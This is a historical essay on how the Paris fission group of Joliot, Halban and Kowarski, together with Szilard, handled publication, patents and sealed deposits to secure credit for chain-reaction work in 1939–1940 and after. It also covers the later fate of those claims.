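Two of these reasons concern credit directly. The group feared that if they kept quiet, physicists who published would eclipse them. They also feared that they would have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power unless they published first.

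The worry about money was well founded. French physicists of the period struggled constantly for funds, and the Curie name had been one of their best ways to raise them. American donors had bought a gram of radium for Marie Curie, and Joliot and his wife Irène, Marie's daughter, did their prize-winning work with part of it. Nuclear power would need far more material. Francis Perrin, a theorist who began helping the group in March, estimated that a self-sustaining mass of uranium oxide would weigh more than fifteen tons. In May Joliot was negotiating with a Belgian mining company for a first delivery of five tons. An unpublished paper would have been little help in persuading a company or a ministry to pay for the next step.

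The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. Nobody had tried this before, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The French apparently did not know that Bohr had agreed to help. Joliot's letter of 19 April confirms that he was worried about laboratories outside the agreement, so the evidence for these doubts does not come from memory alone.

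Joliot told his two colleagues that the secret would leak in any case. He thought German intelligence was good and would soon be reading whatever friendly laboratories mailed each other. Weart adds that German and Soviet physicists surely understood already why chain reactions mattered. Withholding a measurement might still have kept the result from them for a time, as Szilard had argued to Fermi.

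Weart also gives Joliot's belief in the international fellowship of scientists as a reason, citing a selection of Joliot's writings published in 1959. This belief was probably not the deciding reason, though Joliot may well have held it strongly. He called the proposal reasonable and accepted the idea of an agreement, which Fermi never did. After war broke out in September, his group stopped publishing on fission, and in October it recorded new work in a sealed deposit.

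Finally, the three men did not expect a bomb for many years, if ever. They had in mind a bomb made with tons of natural uranium, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating a useful amount of uranium-235. Power stations seemed much closer. They therefore expected to lose out immediately by keeping silent, while any danger from publishing seemed remote. They did not rule out an explosion, however, since one of the patents they filed in early May was for an explosive charge.

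Kowarski gave a further explanation in 1969. He had told Joliot at the time that the only people calling for silence were a "golden circle" of physicists from central Europe, meaning Weisskopf, Szilard, Wigner and Teller. He believed that they wanted the French to lose their lead. The French did have a lead. Blackett later judged that Joliot's team had been ahead of the world in thinking about how to harness atomic energy, and would almost certainly have built the first reactor if Germany had not invaded. *France's Oppenheimer* (Physics Today, 2025) reports Blackett's view but calls it speculative.

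There is no sign that Szilard's friends had any such aim, and they were asking Columbia to make the same sacrifice. Still, a pause would have affected the two groups unequally. The French had already published their claim to have found the neutrons. The next result to establish was how many neutrons each fission released, and only Columbia had already sent a journal its estimate. A general halt at the end of March would have left Columbia with the only dated claim to that number. The French could not have known this, because they had not seen Columbia's papers.

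Kowarski's testimony is also hard to rely on. By 1969 he admitted to a very dark view of human nature, and in the same interviews he hinted, without proof, that Halban's letters explained how the Germans knew so much about the group's work.

### How much of the refusal credit explains

Smyth gave a much simpler explanation in the official American history, writing that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had published one letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Smyth presumably meant a letter from Roberts's group, and his explanation roughly matches the first French cable. But Szilard answered that objection on 6 April, and Joliot still refused within about a day. Roberts's work gave the French a convenient example of news that was already out, but it can hardly have been their whole reason.

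The desire for credit explains the trip to Le Bourget almost entirely, since Kowarski said as much and nobody has suggested another reason for the hurry. Joliot's motive for refusing in April is less clear. Fermi and Pegram, who had no French interests to protect, also concluded that secrecy was pointless, and even Bohr had doubts about it. Joliot could have refused for the reasons he gave Szilard even if he had cared nothing about being first.

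The two motives are also hard to separate, because the group could be eclipsed only if somebody else published. If Joliot had trusted every laboratory to wait, he would have worried much less about priority, though he would still have had to raise money for a reactor without a published result to show. The group's conduct after September is consistent with this. Once France was at war and physicists in Britain and Germany had also gone quiet, the three stopped publishing but still made sure to record the dates of their results. The war also changed much else, including their duty to their own government, so this does not prove that they would have accepted a better-organized plan in April.

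The surviving testimony may exaggerate how much credit mattered. Much of it comes from Kowarski, who had the most to gain from publication, but Joliot made the decision. Some comes from patent proceedings, where a witness had an interest in showing that the French work was early and original. That interest matters more for who discovered what than for why the group refused to wait. On balance, concern for credit seems to have made Joliot less willing to take a chance on an agreement he already expected to fail.

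### The second letter

The group's second letter, sent to *Nature* on 7 April, put the number of neutrons per fission at 3.5 ± 0.7. Even the bottom of that range is above the true value of about 2.5, so the letter made a chain reaction look easier than it is. None of the three was a theorist. They had struggled to calculate the number from their measurements until Francis Perrin helped, but the letter carried only their three names.

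According to Weart, the Paris group's paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

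Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came very close to success and then "failed disastrously". It may not have been so close, since Fermi wanted to publish, Pegram was undecided, and Joliot thought the agreement left out too many laboratories. Szilard took the defeat more calmly. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he very much regretted the lack of a policy that everyone accepted. But he thought that the "really dangerous questions" had not yet come up, and that physicists might later be able to stop certain kinds of publication as "a sort of second line of defense".

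## Patents on the chain reaction

Nine days after *Nature* printed the Paris group's second letter, the group applied for a patent on a device that would draw energy from uranium. It filed two more applications that week, one for an explosive charge. Szilard, who had asked the group not to publish, had applied in London for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier and arranged for the text to stay secret.

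Patents can work against secrecy or for it. Normally an inventor describes an invention fully enough for others to make it, and in return the state gives the inventor a monopoly for some years. This puts the description into print. It also rewards an early claim: in Britain the first person to apply had the better right, so an inventor who waited out of caution could lose the invention to someone less cautious. But a patent office dates an application when it arrives, long before printing anything, and some states can stop the printing. An inventor with a secret patent therefore has an official date without having published a paper. (A sealed deposit also fixes a date, but not one that counts for a patent.)

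A paper could establish priority in measuring the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases, but a patent application could not, because patents cover only devices and processes. An early application could still protect a claim to money and to some control over any industry that grew out of the measurement.

### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard first applied for a patent on the chain reaction in March 1934, almost five years before Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium. The reaction required an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and he did not know which element, if any, did this.

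In June he moved the chain reaction into a separate application, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements", which he completed in April 1935. Much of it depended on particles that nobody had shown to exist. In one scheme, a carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of neutrons bound together and releases a single neutron. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and releases a bound pair, which goes on to the next carbon nucleus. Such a chain could continue but not grow, since each step only replaces one particle with another. For a growing chain, Szilard suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two. That reaction uses about 1.7 million electron volts of energy each time, though atomic masses published in the early 1930s suggested that it would release energy.

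He designed a simple power plant for a fuel he had not yet identified, with a neutron source, a heat exchanger and a turbine. He also saw that the size of the fuel mattered, because neutrons escape through the surface. If the thickness exceeded a critical value, he wrote, "I can produce an explosion." His March application had come closer to the truth, naming uranium and thorium as elements that might support a chain of single neutrons. He based this on their instability and did not foresee that their nuclei could split. That passage does not appear in the patent that Britain finally issued.

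The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, calls the patent speculative and rejects the common description of it as a patent on the atomic bomb. He also thinks British officials had good reason to doubt its importance. Szilard wanted it secret because he believed a working chain reaction could be used in war. Assigning it to the Admiralty allowed the patent office to accept the text in March 1936 without publishing it, and it remained unpublished until September 1949.

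By assigning the patent, Szilard gave up any income from it and, for thirteen years, any public credit. He kept his priority date, but it did little for him in 1939. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski could not have cited the patent because they had no access to it. Even if they had, it contained no measurement and no usable fuel, so it could not have affected their claim to have found neutrons from fission. The patent does prove that Szilard was thinking about neutron chain reactions before anyone knew how to produce one.

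British physicists who heard that Szilard was patenting nuclear processes suspected, with some reason, that he wanted to make money. He had a second, open patent on making radioactive elements with neutrons, which hospitals might have paid for. Delime reports that in 1934 he had also tried to bring Fermi, Cockcroft, Joliot and others into a company that would manage the income from their patents. Szilard told Fermi in March 1936 that he took out patents only to hand them to a third party, who would put the money back into research. But his colleagues could see the patents more easily than the motive, and they could not read the secret patent, from which he stood to gain nothing. Keeping an invention secret for safety looks much like keeping it secret for profit, which cannot have helped Szilard when he asked the same people to keep their own results quiet.

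### Four inventors in Paris

The Paris group began to think about industrial uses, and so about patents, in late March 1939. According to Kowarski, Francis Perrin was the first to propose filing. Perrin feared that rich companies, perhaps foreign ones, would patent even minor parts of the technology and use those patents to block research. He wanted control to stay in France, with scientists in a public institution. Others were thinking about nuclear patents too, including Ernest Lawrence, who in April was considering one on making radioactive isotopes with Berkeley's cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator.

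Halban was already in favor of taking out patents. In the German-speaking scientific world where he had trained, researchers had worked with industry since the nineteenth century, and he did not hide that he would be happy to get rich from fission. Joliot was against patenting at first. He was a socialist and thought it wrong to profit from his research, and the Curies had always left practical applications to others. To persuade him, Perrin, who also had socialist leanings, avoided politics and appealed to his patriotism.

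Kowarski found commerce distasteful and doubted that patents would work. He argued that the patents would be invalid if the group's idea was too incomplete to describe a real invention. Even if they were valid, nuclear power would be so important that no government would let patent law determine who controlled it. "I don't think we will get rich that way," he remembered saying. The American authorities later proved him right on both points.

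Joliot eventually agreed and then, in Halban's words, pursued the plan "enthusiastically and even gaily". He went to Henri Laugier, director of the Caisse Nationale de la Recherche Scientifique, the state research fund. The four men assigned their rights to the fund. A committee that included all four was to give at least half of any income to research teams. Kowarski recalled that Joliot insisted on equal rights for every member of the group.

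With help from a patent specialist, they filed three applications:

- **1 May, devices for producing energy.** The group described a mass of uranium mixed with a light material that slows neutrons down, inside an envelope that reflects escaping neutrons back. The heat could be used to make steam.
- **2 May, methods of stabilising such a device.** They proposed several ways to keep the reaction from running away, such as inserting materials that absorb neutrons, or moving parts of the uranium together and apart.
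- **4 May, improvements to explosive charges.** They set out the principle of a fission bomb.

All three applications list four inventors, so Perrin received on the patents the credit that he had not received in *Nature*.

### Uranium from the Congo

On the day of the explosives patent application, Joliot wrote to the Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian company that mined uranium ore in the Congo for its radium and treated the uranium as a by-product. The company was an old partner of the Paris laboratory. It used methods derived from the Curies' work and in return sold the laboratory radium cheaply.

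He met the company's president, Edgar Sengier, in Brussels on 8 May, and a draft agreement was ready in Paris five days later. The company would supply five tons of uranium oxide for a trial and another fifty if the trial succeeded. A joint syndicate would exploit the results, and the company would take 20 percent of the income in France, 80 percent in Belgium and half elsewhere. Joliot and the head of the company's radium department initialled the draft while they waited for the French government to approve it.

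Halban thought the terms were poor. On holiday in Switzerland, he wrote to Joliot that the company would get about half of the profits for a trivial outlay, and suggested that the research fund should receive a quarter of the shares in exchange for the patents. He cautiously asked whether they might consult one of the "friendly sharks" in his family. Delime, who found the draft of this letter among Halban's papers, notes that Halban was the only one in the group to press such concerns.

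Nobody signed the formal agreement. The lawyers struggled with a partnership between a foreign company and a French public body, and the German invasion ended the negotiations. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who later worked with Halban and Kowarski, suspected that the company had also become less eager after British scientists told it how important uranium might be. The company still delivered a little over five tons of uranium oxide in early June 1939, and about eight tons in all by June 1940.

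The group had feared that it could not raise money for nuclear power without publishing first. The deal with Union Minière is some evidence for this, since Sengier agreed within days of meeting Joliot, who had recently published two letters in *Nature*. But Joliot also had a Nobel Prize, a long connection with the company and three patent applications that nobody outside the group had read. He explained the prospects to Sengier in person, which he could have done without publishing the neutron count. A research group without his reputation would have had more trouble.

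### Whether the patent plans favoured publication

The dates give some reason to suspect that patents influenced the group's decision to publish. The group began to discuss patents in late March, refused Weisskopf's proposal in the first week of April, submitted its neutron count for publication on 7 April and filed for patents in May. A group that hoped to own part of a new industry might well have disliked an open-ended delay.

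Patent law, however, gave the group a reason to file before publishing. In France and Britain, an inventor who described an invention in print before applying could lose the right to a patent. The letters in *Nature* reported measurements and did not describe a reactor, so they probably did no harm to the applications. But any competent physicist or company could learn from them that a reactor might work, at a time when the group had protected nothing. If patents had been Joliot's main concern, he would have done better to withhold the neutron count until May. The group did file first once, applying for a patent on stabilising a reactor before *Nature* published Halban and Adler's paper on controlling the reaction with cadmium.

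Fermi's earlier experience also suggests that patents make physicists less open. *The invisible businessman* (Turchetti, 2006) describes how Fermi's group in Rome became more guarded about its findings after discovering in 1934 that slowed neutrons are much better than fast ones at making elements radioactive. The agents handling the group's patents pressed its members to ask before sharing results with colleagues abroad.

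Patents could still have given the Paris group a reason to reject Weisskopf's terms, which included sending manuscripts to laboratories abroad. If the group was preparing to file, those terms would have required it to show its results to its closest rivals, including Szilard, who was known for taking out patents. This is only an inference, and Joliot did not mention patents when he explained his refusal to Szilard on 19 April.

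Joliot made the decision to publish and at first did not want to file for patents, which also suggests that patents were not his motive. Kowarski remembered Perrin opening his case for patents by telling the others that they now had proof that a chain reaction was possible. That sounds more like April, after the neutron count, than late March. These are recollections from thirty years later, and *Making War Patents Profitable* (Galvez-Behar, 2022) portrays Joliot as a man with a patenting strategy before, during and after the war. Still, publication probably did more to bring about the patents than the prospect of patents did to bring about publication. Once the neutron count was in print, anyone could start designing a reactor, and Perrin's fear that a company would block the group became urgent.

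The applications would also have suited a policy of silence, because they gave the group a priority date for its reactor and its bomb, and the French patent office had published none of them when war broke out. In April and May 1940 Joliot, Halban and Kowarski filed two more applications in France, this time in secret. They could have tried to file secretly in 1939, but a secret patent would not have given them priority for the neutron count.

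### Secret applications in Britain and America

The research fund's applications reached the United States on 5 and 6 April 1940. Ten weeks later France fell, and Halban and Kowarski escaped to Britain with the group's stock of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons while absorbing very few. They refiled the energy and stabilisation applications there and kept filing new ones. Halban said that Joliot, who stayed in France, had told him on the night of 16 June to deal with the patents as he thought best. Halban had no written instruction, but the British accepted his word.

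Nobody in the laboratory could publish under secrecy, but being named on a patent still served as credit. The patents gave Halban authority because he could decide who was named, with no outside reader to object. Jules Guéron, a French chemist who joined the exiles in Cambridge, recalled that he was once listed as an inventor on a new application and later found that his name had been removed. Halban had put in Newell, an engineer from Imperial Chemical Industries who had done nothing for the invention but whose goodwill Halban wanted.

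In September 1942 Halban and Kowarski signed contracts with the British government. Halban promised to do his best to get Britain the rights to the 1939 inventions outside France, and in exchange France would receive the French rights to most of the later ones. The inventors were to get 12.6 percent of the profits. The contracts committed Britain to sharing secret technology with France, and the Americans did not learn the details until the autumn of 1944.

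On 7 March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the American government, wrote to the commissioner of patents, Conway Coe, about applications by "Joliot and Halbane" in "a special field of some difficulty". *This Week in Nuclear History*, also by Wellerstein, explains that if the patent office granted the applications, it would publish a description of a nuclear reactor and give foreigners, one of them living in occupied Paris, a claim on the technology. If the government fought the applications in court, it would have to discuss atomic energy in public.

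Coe used a law from the First World War that allowed him to declare an application secret. The patent office then stopped examining it, and any dispute over priority or payment had to wait until the secrecy ended. Szilard had chosen secrecy for his own patent, whereas Bush and Coe imposed it on the French. In May 1942 they appointed a physicist, William Shurcliff, to look for other applications that might reveal the bomb project. He had blocked 131 by October 1944.

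Bush also wanted the government to own the whole field. By January 1947 the project's patent staff had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed about 2,100 secret applications. Bush, who believed strongly in patents, later wrote that he had probably destroyed more property than any other living man, because he gave up the private rights in so many inventions.

Szilard resisted signing over his rights in the first reactors because he hoped to use them to gain a say in how the project was run. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, told him to sign or leave, and Szilard signed, reasoning that he would have even less influence from outside. The government applied for a patent on the reactor in December 1944, naming Fermi and Szilard as inventors, and the patent office issued it in May 1955. The two men received credit for the invention but no longer controlled it. Other inventors waited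 much longer for recognition. James Brusie's patent application for a method of testing nickel parts, filed in September 1945, remained secret until 2003, and he had died by the time the patent was issued in 2004.

### What the French claims came to

Britain granted both reactor patents in 1948, and France granted the patent on explosive charges a few years later. In the United States, the Alien Property Custodian, who controlled seized foreign property, had taken over the two applications. Patent examiners rejected both because the descriptions were too incomplete to show how to build a reactor. The patent office's board of appeals upheld the rejections, and nobody took the matter to court.

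The French tried again with one of their secret inventions of 1940, a reactor using uranium enriched in the isotope 235. For the reactor's design, they referred back to the 1939 inventions. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals turned them down in *Application of Jean Frederic Joliot et al*, where Judge Martin (1959) ruled that they could not rely on descriptions already found insufficient. The French complained that the Custodian had mishandled the 1939 applications, but Martin replied that the Custodian had owned them at the time and that his actions bound the inventors.

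The weakness was real, because the group had given no quantities for the uranium or for the material that slows neutrons, and had written that experiments would make the critical mass easy to estimate. It could hardly have done better in May 1939, since it had not yet received the uranium for those experiments. A second judge, Giles Rich, objected, as Kowarski had foreseen twenty years earlier, that patents reward working inventions and not theories, however valuable the theories might be to other scientists.

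Wellerstein finds the result somewhat unfair. By 1959 working reactors existed, and the French description was bound to look vague next to Fermi and Szilard's detailed patent. He thinks the patent office would probably have granted the applications in the ordinary way if they had concerned any other industry and had not been made secret. The British grants partly support this, though the British texts may have been revised after 1939. The French group got an early date by filing before it could describe a complete machine, but secrecy and seizure then kept it from defending the applications.

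The inventors could also ask for money without holding a valid patent. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly and cancelled patents useful only for that purpose. It also set up the Patent Compensation Board, as Judge Wright (1963) recounted in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*. Halban testified before the Board in 1957. The French atomic energy commission had taken over the patents, and after the defeat over them it pursued an award from the Board. The case fills much of Halban's correspondence from 1962 until his death in 1964, and Kowarski was still giving evidence in 1967, twenty-eight years after the first application. Whether the Board ever paid the French anything is uncertain.

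Fermi's group from Rome did better with its slow-neutron patent. The patent described a process that already worked, and the United States granted it in 1940, before Bush's secrecy programme began. The government used the process to make plutonium and then argued for years about paying for it. In 1953, eighteen years after the inventors' American application, the Atomic Energy Commission gave them $300,000. According to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006), this was far less than the two sides had first agreed on.

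## Sealed deposits in Paris and London

Soon after war broke out in September 1939, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had a way to calculate whether a mixture of uranium and other materials would sustain a chain reaction, and had concluded that the mixture they were testing would not. They could not patent a formula or a failed experiment, and a published paper would also have reached German readers. On 30 October they left a text in a sealed packet with the French Academy of Sciences.

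The Columbia physicists had sent their papers to an editor who expected to print them. The Academy did not commit to printing the text, and nobody there would read it until someone had the packet opened.

### How the Academy dates a closed packet

Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a sealed deposit gives a discovery a definite date without publication. The procedure has five steps:

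1. The author closes the packet and writes a name and address on it. A title and a wax seal are optional, but the Academy refuses adhesive tape.
2. The author puts the packet in a second envelope and sends it to the Academy's permanent secretaries, with a letter asking them to accept it.
3. The secretariat writes the date of acceptance and a serial number on the packet, in a special register, and on a receipt for the author.
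4. The Academy stores the packet unread in its archives.
5. After at least two years, the author can send in the receipt with a signed request to open the packet. A commission then reads the contents, consults outside experts if it wishes, and decides what to do with them.

Matching the packet, register and receipt proves the date of deposit. An author who wanted to backdate a discovery would have to alter a register that the Academy keeps. Authors may take a packet back unopened. Their heirs may have it opened but may not remove it. If several people made the deposit, all those still living must sign any request. After a hundred years the Academy may open a packet without asking anyone.

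Not all of this applied in 1939. In 1860 the Academy gave itself the right to open packets after a century, according to Hemmungs Wirtén's *Pushing the Patented Enveloppe* (2019), but it set up the commission only in 1976. The two-year wait cannot be an original rule, since in January 1847 the Academy opened a packet it had received the month before.

Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired the commission, described the collection in Pour la Science (2013). They date the first deposit to 1735, though mathematicians had left sealed packets with the Academy's secretary since at least 1697. By 1983 the Academy had received more than 16,000 deposits. The depositors included engineers, doctors, professors, army officers and artisans, and few asked for their packets back or had them opened. Carosella and Buser suggest that a packet mattered to its author only if a rival claimed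 the discovery before the author had published it.

Many early depositors wanted to protect machines they had invented. The first packet the commission opened, in 1976, begins with the inventor's fear that the workman building the machines would give away the design. But under a law of 1844, a packet opened after someone had applied for a patent could not count as evidence that its author had the invention first. If a company had applied in 1941 to patent a reactor that the Paris group had described in its packet, the group could not have used the packet to defeat the claim. This was one reason to keep filing patents, as the group did in secret the spring after it made the deposit.

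French law also gave scientists no property rights in a discovery itself. Hemmungs Wirtén describes how a League of Nations commission, whose members included Joliot's future mother-in-law, Marie Curie, tried to change this in the 1920s. The commission argued that the law should protect scientific ideas and not only their applications, but the plan failed. A depositor could therefore hope only for recognition from other scientists.

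Sealed deposits sometimes secured credit. In January 1847 the Academy opened a packet from an American, Charles Jackson, who described how inhaling ether made patients insensible to pain. William Morton claimed the same discovery, and the Academy, relying on Jackson's packet, gave each of them a prize. Jackson was fortunate that the Academy both held his evidence and awarded prizes, and that it opened the packet while priority was still in dispute.

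However, the date of a deposit does not show that a discovery is real. In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He published fourteen notes on the rays in two years. For four of the notes, he had secured his priority some weeks or months earlier by depositing sealed packets with very similar titles. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays, which did not exist.

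### Deposit no. 11.620

The group's packet, number 11.620, resulted from experiments in the summer of 1939. According to Delime, the group filled copper spheres with damp uranium oxide, placed them in a large tank of water, and measured how many neutrons came out with a neutron source inside. The water in the mixture served as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more easily.

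A sphere 50 centimetres across produced what the group called a convergent chain reaction. In a 1964 interview with Stephane Groueff, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has put online, Kowarski gave the example of 100 neutrons that produce 80 in the next generation, then 64, then about 51. In that example k, the growth factor per generation, is 0.8, and the chain reaches a total of 500 neutrons, including the original 100, before it dies out.

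The group submitted a paper on this at the end of August, and it appeared in October with Perrin as a co-author alongside the other three. It was their last open publication on the subject before the war stopped them from publishing, and it was not their best work. Kowarski admitted in 1969 that they had been hurrying to get results that would impress the government. When an experiment needed a correction, they would estimate its size by plausible reasoning instead of measuring it. He called the work "definitely slapdash from the scientific point of view". Fermi replied "Not much" when Szilard asked him in February 1940 what he had thought of the paper.

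By then the group had done better work, but Fermi could not see it. On 21 September Kowarski discovered why the summer's results disagreed with the neutron count from April. Some neutrons that left the sphere had bounced back into it from the surrounding water, and the group had not allowed for this properly. He then worked out an equation for k using quantities the group could measure or estimate. On 7 October he used it to predict the outcome for a sphere 90 centimetres across. The experiment, carried out over the next few days, agreed with his prediction, but k was far below 1.

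Textbooks now give a simple version of this equation, the four-factor formula, for a mass of material so large that no neutrons escape:

k = η × ε × r × f

- η is the number of neutrons released for each slow neutron that the uranium absorbs. In natural uranium it is about 1.3, because many of the absorbed neutrons cause no fission.
- ε is a small bonus, slightly above 1, for fissions caused by neutrons that are still fast.
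- r is the chance that a neutron slows down without being captured on the way by uranium-238, the common isotope.
- f is the share of slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs, the rest being lost to the moderator and impurities.

Kowarski's version had six factors. In the modern form, the extra two allow for neutrons that escape through the surface while fast or after slowing down.

If η is 1.3 and ε is close to 1, r × f must be at least about 0.77 to keep the reaction going. Ordinary water makes this very difficult because, as Placzek had told the Columbia group, more water raises r but lowers f. In a uniform mixture, no proportion of water to uranium makes both factors large enough.

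The three physicists reached the same conclusion in their sealed text, writing that a growing chain was "almost certainly impossible" in a uniform mixture of hydrogen and natural uranium. They gave three possible remedies, each improving a different factor. Enriching the uranium in the isotope 235 raises η. Separating the uranium from the moderator in lumps or layers raises r, because neutrons can slow down away from the uranium. Replacing ordinary water with heavy water raises f.

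The text would have saved a German physicist some months of work on ordinary water and shown which materials to buy. But the group probably did not keep the Germans from heavy water for long. In January 1940 the German chemical company IG Farben was already trying to place a large order with Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian producer.

The three men left no known explanation of why they chose a sealed deposit. The physicist Pierre Radvanyi, in Europhysics News, reports only that after war broke out they continued the work, stopped publishing the results, and sent a sealed letter to the Academy. Their laboratories had become semi-military establishments, which is reason enough for not publishing. But military secrecy did not require them to send a copy to the Academy, since a locked drawer would have kept the text just as secret, so they must have wanted a record of the date that other people would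 accept.

The group obtained funding while keeping quiet, although its members had feared in April that silence would cost them money. Joliot approached the minister of armaments, Raoul Dautry, who had become interested in nuclear energy through a popular science magazine. In February 1940 Joliot gave him a five-page report, written by Kowarski, on what the work required. Dautry approved 500,000 francs to expand one of Joliot's laboratories, twice its annual budget, and sent agents to bring back Norway's whole stock of heavy water. Joliot's standing as a Nobel laureate helped, but in wartime a private report to a minister could bring in money that the group had thought only a publication could attract.

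The Academy opened the packet on 10 August 1948 because Kowarski insisted, and its journal, the *Comptes rendus*, seems to have printed the text the following year. The packet held no secrets by the time it was opened, so the only thing left to gain from opening it was credit. American officials had published Smyth's history of the bomb project in August 1945, and Kowarski was four months away from starting up France's first reactor.

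### The formula that went to Fermi

In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977), Weart compared the wartime groups and counted at least six independent discoveries of the four-factor version of the formula, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Most of the groups then ignored it. Only the French and Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, and they did so in entirely different ways. Weart mainly wanted to know whether physics has to develop along a single path, and he concluded that it does not.

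The count also matters for credit. Delime observes that the literature usually credits Kowarski's equation to Fermi, and explains this by the lack of French publications during the war. That can only be part of the reason, because Fermi's team also worked in secret, and the German and Soviet discoverers lost the credit to him too.

Fermi also benefited from his team's starting the first reactor in December 1942, because physicists learned about the theory together with a working machine. Smyth then described the American project in print three years before the Academy opened the French packet. Joliot and his colleagues could presumably have asked the Academy to open it as soon as the war ended. By waiting, they let the American account become the standard one. An earlier opening might have earned them a share of the credit, but given the six independent discoveries and the fame of Fermi's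 reactor, physicists would probably still have associated the theory with his name.

Kowarski lost more than Joliot and Halban, who already had reputations, because the calculation of 21 September was his first important theoretical work. The deposit carried all three names, as the group had agreed to sign everything jointly, and by his own account Joliot had written most of the text. It proved that the group had its results by 30 October 1939, but it could not show who had thought of them.

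He followed it with an experiment to compare heavy water with carbon as a moderator, which a technician carried out on 16 November. Kowarski's naturalization papers have the same date and give his profession as secretary. By the end of the winter he had persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on heavy water, but physicists in Britain and America did not know this when he later joined them. In 1961 the historian Ronald Clark attributed the idea of using heavy water to Halban. Historians began to correct the record only after Kowarski gave long interviews, starting in 1969, and Weart examined the group's papers.

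An early report that Halban and Kowarski wrote in England does mention Kowarski's leading part in the choice and Joliot's initial reluctance. Delime uses it to confirm the account Kowarski gave nearly thirty years later. A secret document that records who did what can therefore protect a junior scientist better than a sealed one that lists the authors together, if a historian eventually reads it.

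### Twelve papers in a London safe

Halban and Kowarski continued their work in Cambridge after the fall of France. In December 1940 they tested a mixture of uranium oxide and heavy water in an aluminium sphere, which they kept rotating so the powder would not settle. They surrounded it with mineral oil instead of water, because any heavy water that leaked into ordinary water would have been lost. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, Kowarski told Groueff that the experiment had left the possibility of a growing chain reaction "ninety-five percent proved".

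The British and American governments soon knew about this result, but scientists outside the secret projects did not. Senior British colleagues began lodging the two men's papers with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to preserve a claim for later. On 5 December 1940 its assistant secretary wrote to Blackett, the physicist who had supported Szilard's plan in 1939, to acknowledge the paper "On the nucleus of uranium". According to the Royal Society's *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies*, the assistant secretary had put the paper in the safe, as Blackett wished, and a note recorded its entry in the register. As in Paris, the two men had a register entry and a receipt from an institution with no stake in their claim.

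The Society received twelve papers in this way. The Royal Society's *Papers concerning nuclear fission by Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski* names Blackett, the engineer David Pye and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, as depositors, though later news reports gave the impression that Chadwick had sent them all. The archivist Virginia Mills reports that Chadwick asked the Society to look after one of the papers because it would be "inadvisable" to publish it. The papers explained what a nuclear reactor needed and how to turn uranium into plutonium, a new element that could be used in bombs.

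This arrangement was a cross between a sealed deposit and a held submission. The Society filed its letter to Blackett among its referees' reports, with the records of papers submitted for publication, and the depositors meant the papers to appear eventually in "Proceedings C". The Society's regular *Proceedings* had only A and B series, so C was presumably planned for papers held back during the war. The Royal Society's *Original envelopes in which sensitive papers on nuclear fission were sealed* describes the thirteen envelopes. One carries the note "Proceedings C", and others have red wax seals or the stamp "On His Majesty's Secret Service".

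The Society was to keep the papers sealed "until conditions allow" publication. Chadwick and the others had the war in mind, and nobody could have known in 1941 when it would end. But the phrase specified neither a review date nor who would decide that conditions had changed. In Paris, the authors could ask for their packet, and the Academy could open it after a century if they did not. Halban and Kowarski's British colleagues made no comparable provision.

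The papers stayed sealed for more than sixty years. Danger cannot explain so long a delay, since the American patent office published Fermi and Szilard's detailed description of a reactor in 1955. The Society seems to have lost track of the papers. Its head of library and archives, Keith Moore, said in 2007 that staff had only recently come across them while cataloguing the archives (History News Network, *70 year-old nuclear reactor instructions revealed*, an extract from a BBC report). On 31 May 2007 the physicist Brian Cox broke the seals at an event for the seventy-fifth anniversary of the discovery of the neutron.

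Halban had died in 1964 and Kowarski in 1979. The London papers were securely dated, and Kowarski could have used them in the 1960s, when he was giving evidence about the group's inventions and telling historians about his part in the work. By the time the papers were opened, historians had long since settled most of what the papers could have proved, and the press covered the opening as a story about lost reactor instructions.

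### Doeblin's notebook

In February 1940, four months after Joliot's group made its deposit, the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent one to the Academy in Paris. Doeblin, who was 24, had fled Germany with his family in 1933 and was serving in the French army. His deposit was a school notebook of work on Kolmogorov's equation, which describes how the probable position of a randomly drifting particle changes over time. He wanted to keep the work safe and planned to develop it after the war. He did not think it dangerous, so he was not withholding it in the sense that the physicists were withholding theirs. He took his own life in June, as his regiment was collapsing.

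The notebook included an early form of a rule that is now basic to the mathematics of random motion. In ordinary calculus, if x changes by a tiny amount dx, a smooth function f(x) changes by f′(x) dx, and terms in (dx)² are too small to matter. A randomly drifting particle moves so erratically that the squares of its steps do not vanish but add up to the time elapsed. In the simplest case the rule therefore has an extra term:

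df = f′(x) dx + ½ f″(x) dt

The Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô found the rule independently and published it in the 1940s. Doeblin's notebook stayed in the Academy's archives while mathematicians named the rule after Itô and it became a standard tool in physics and finance.

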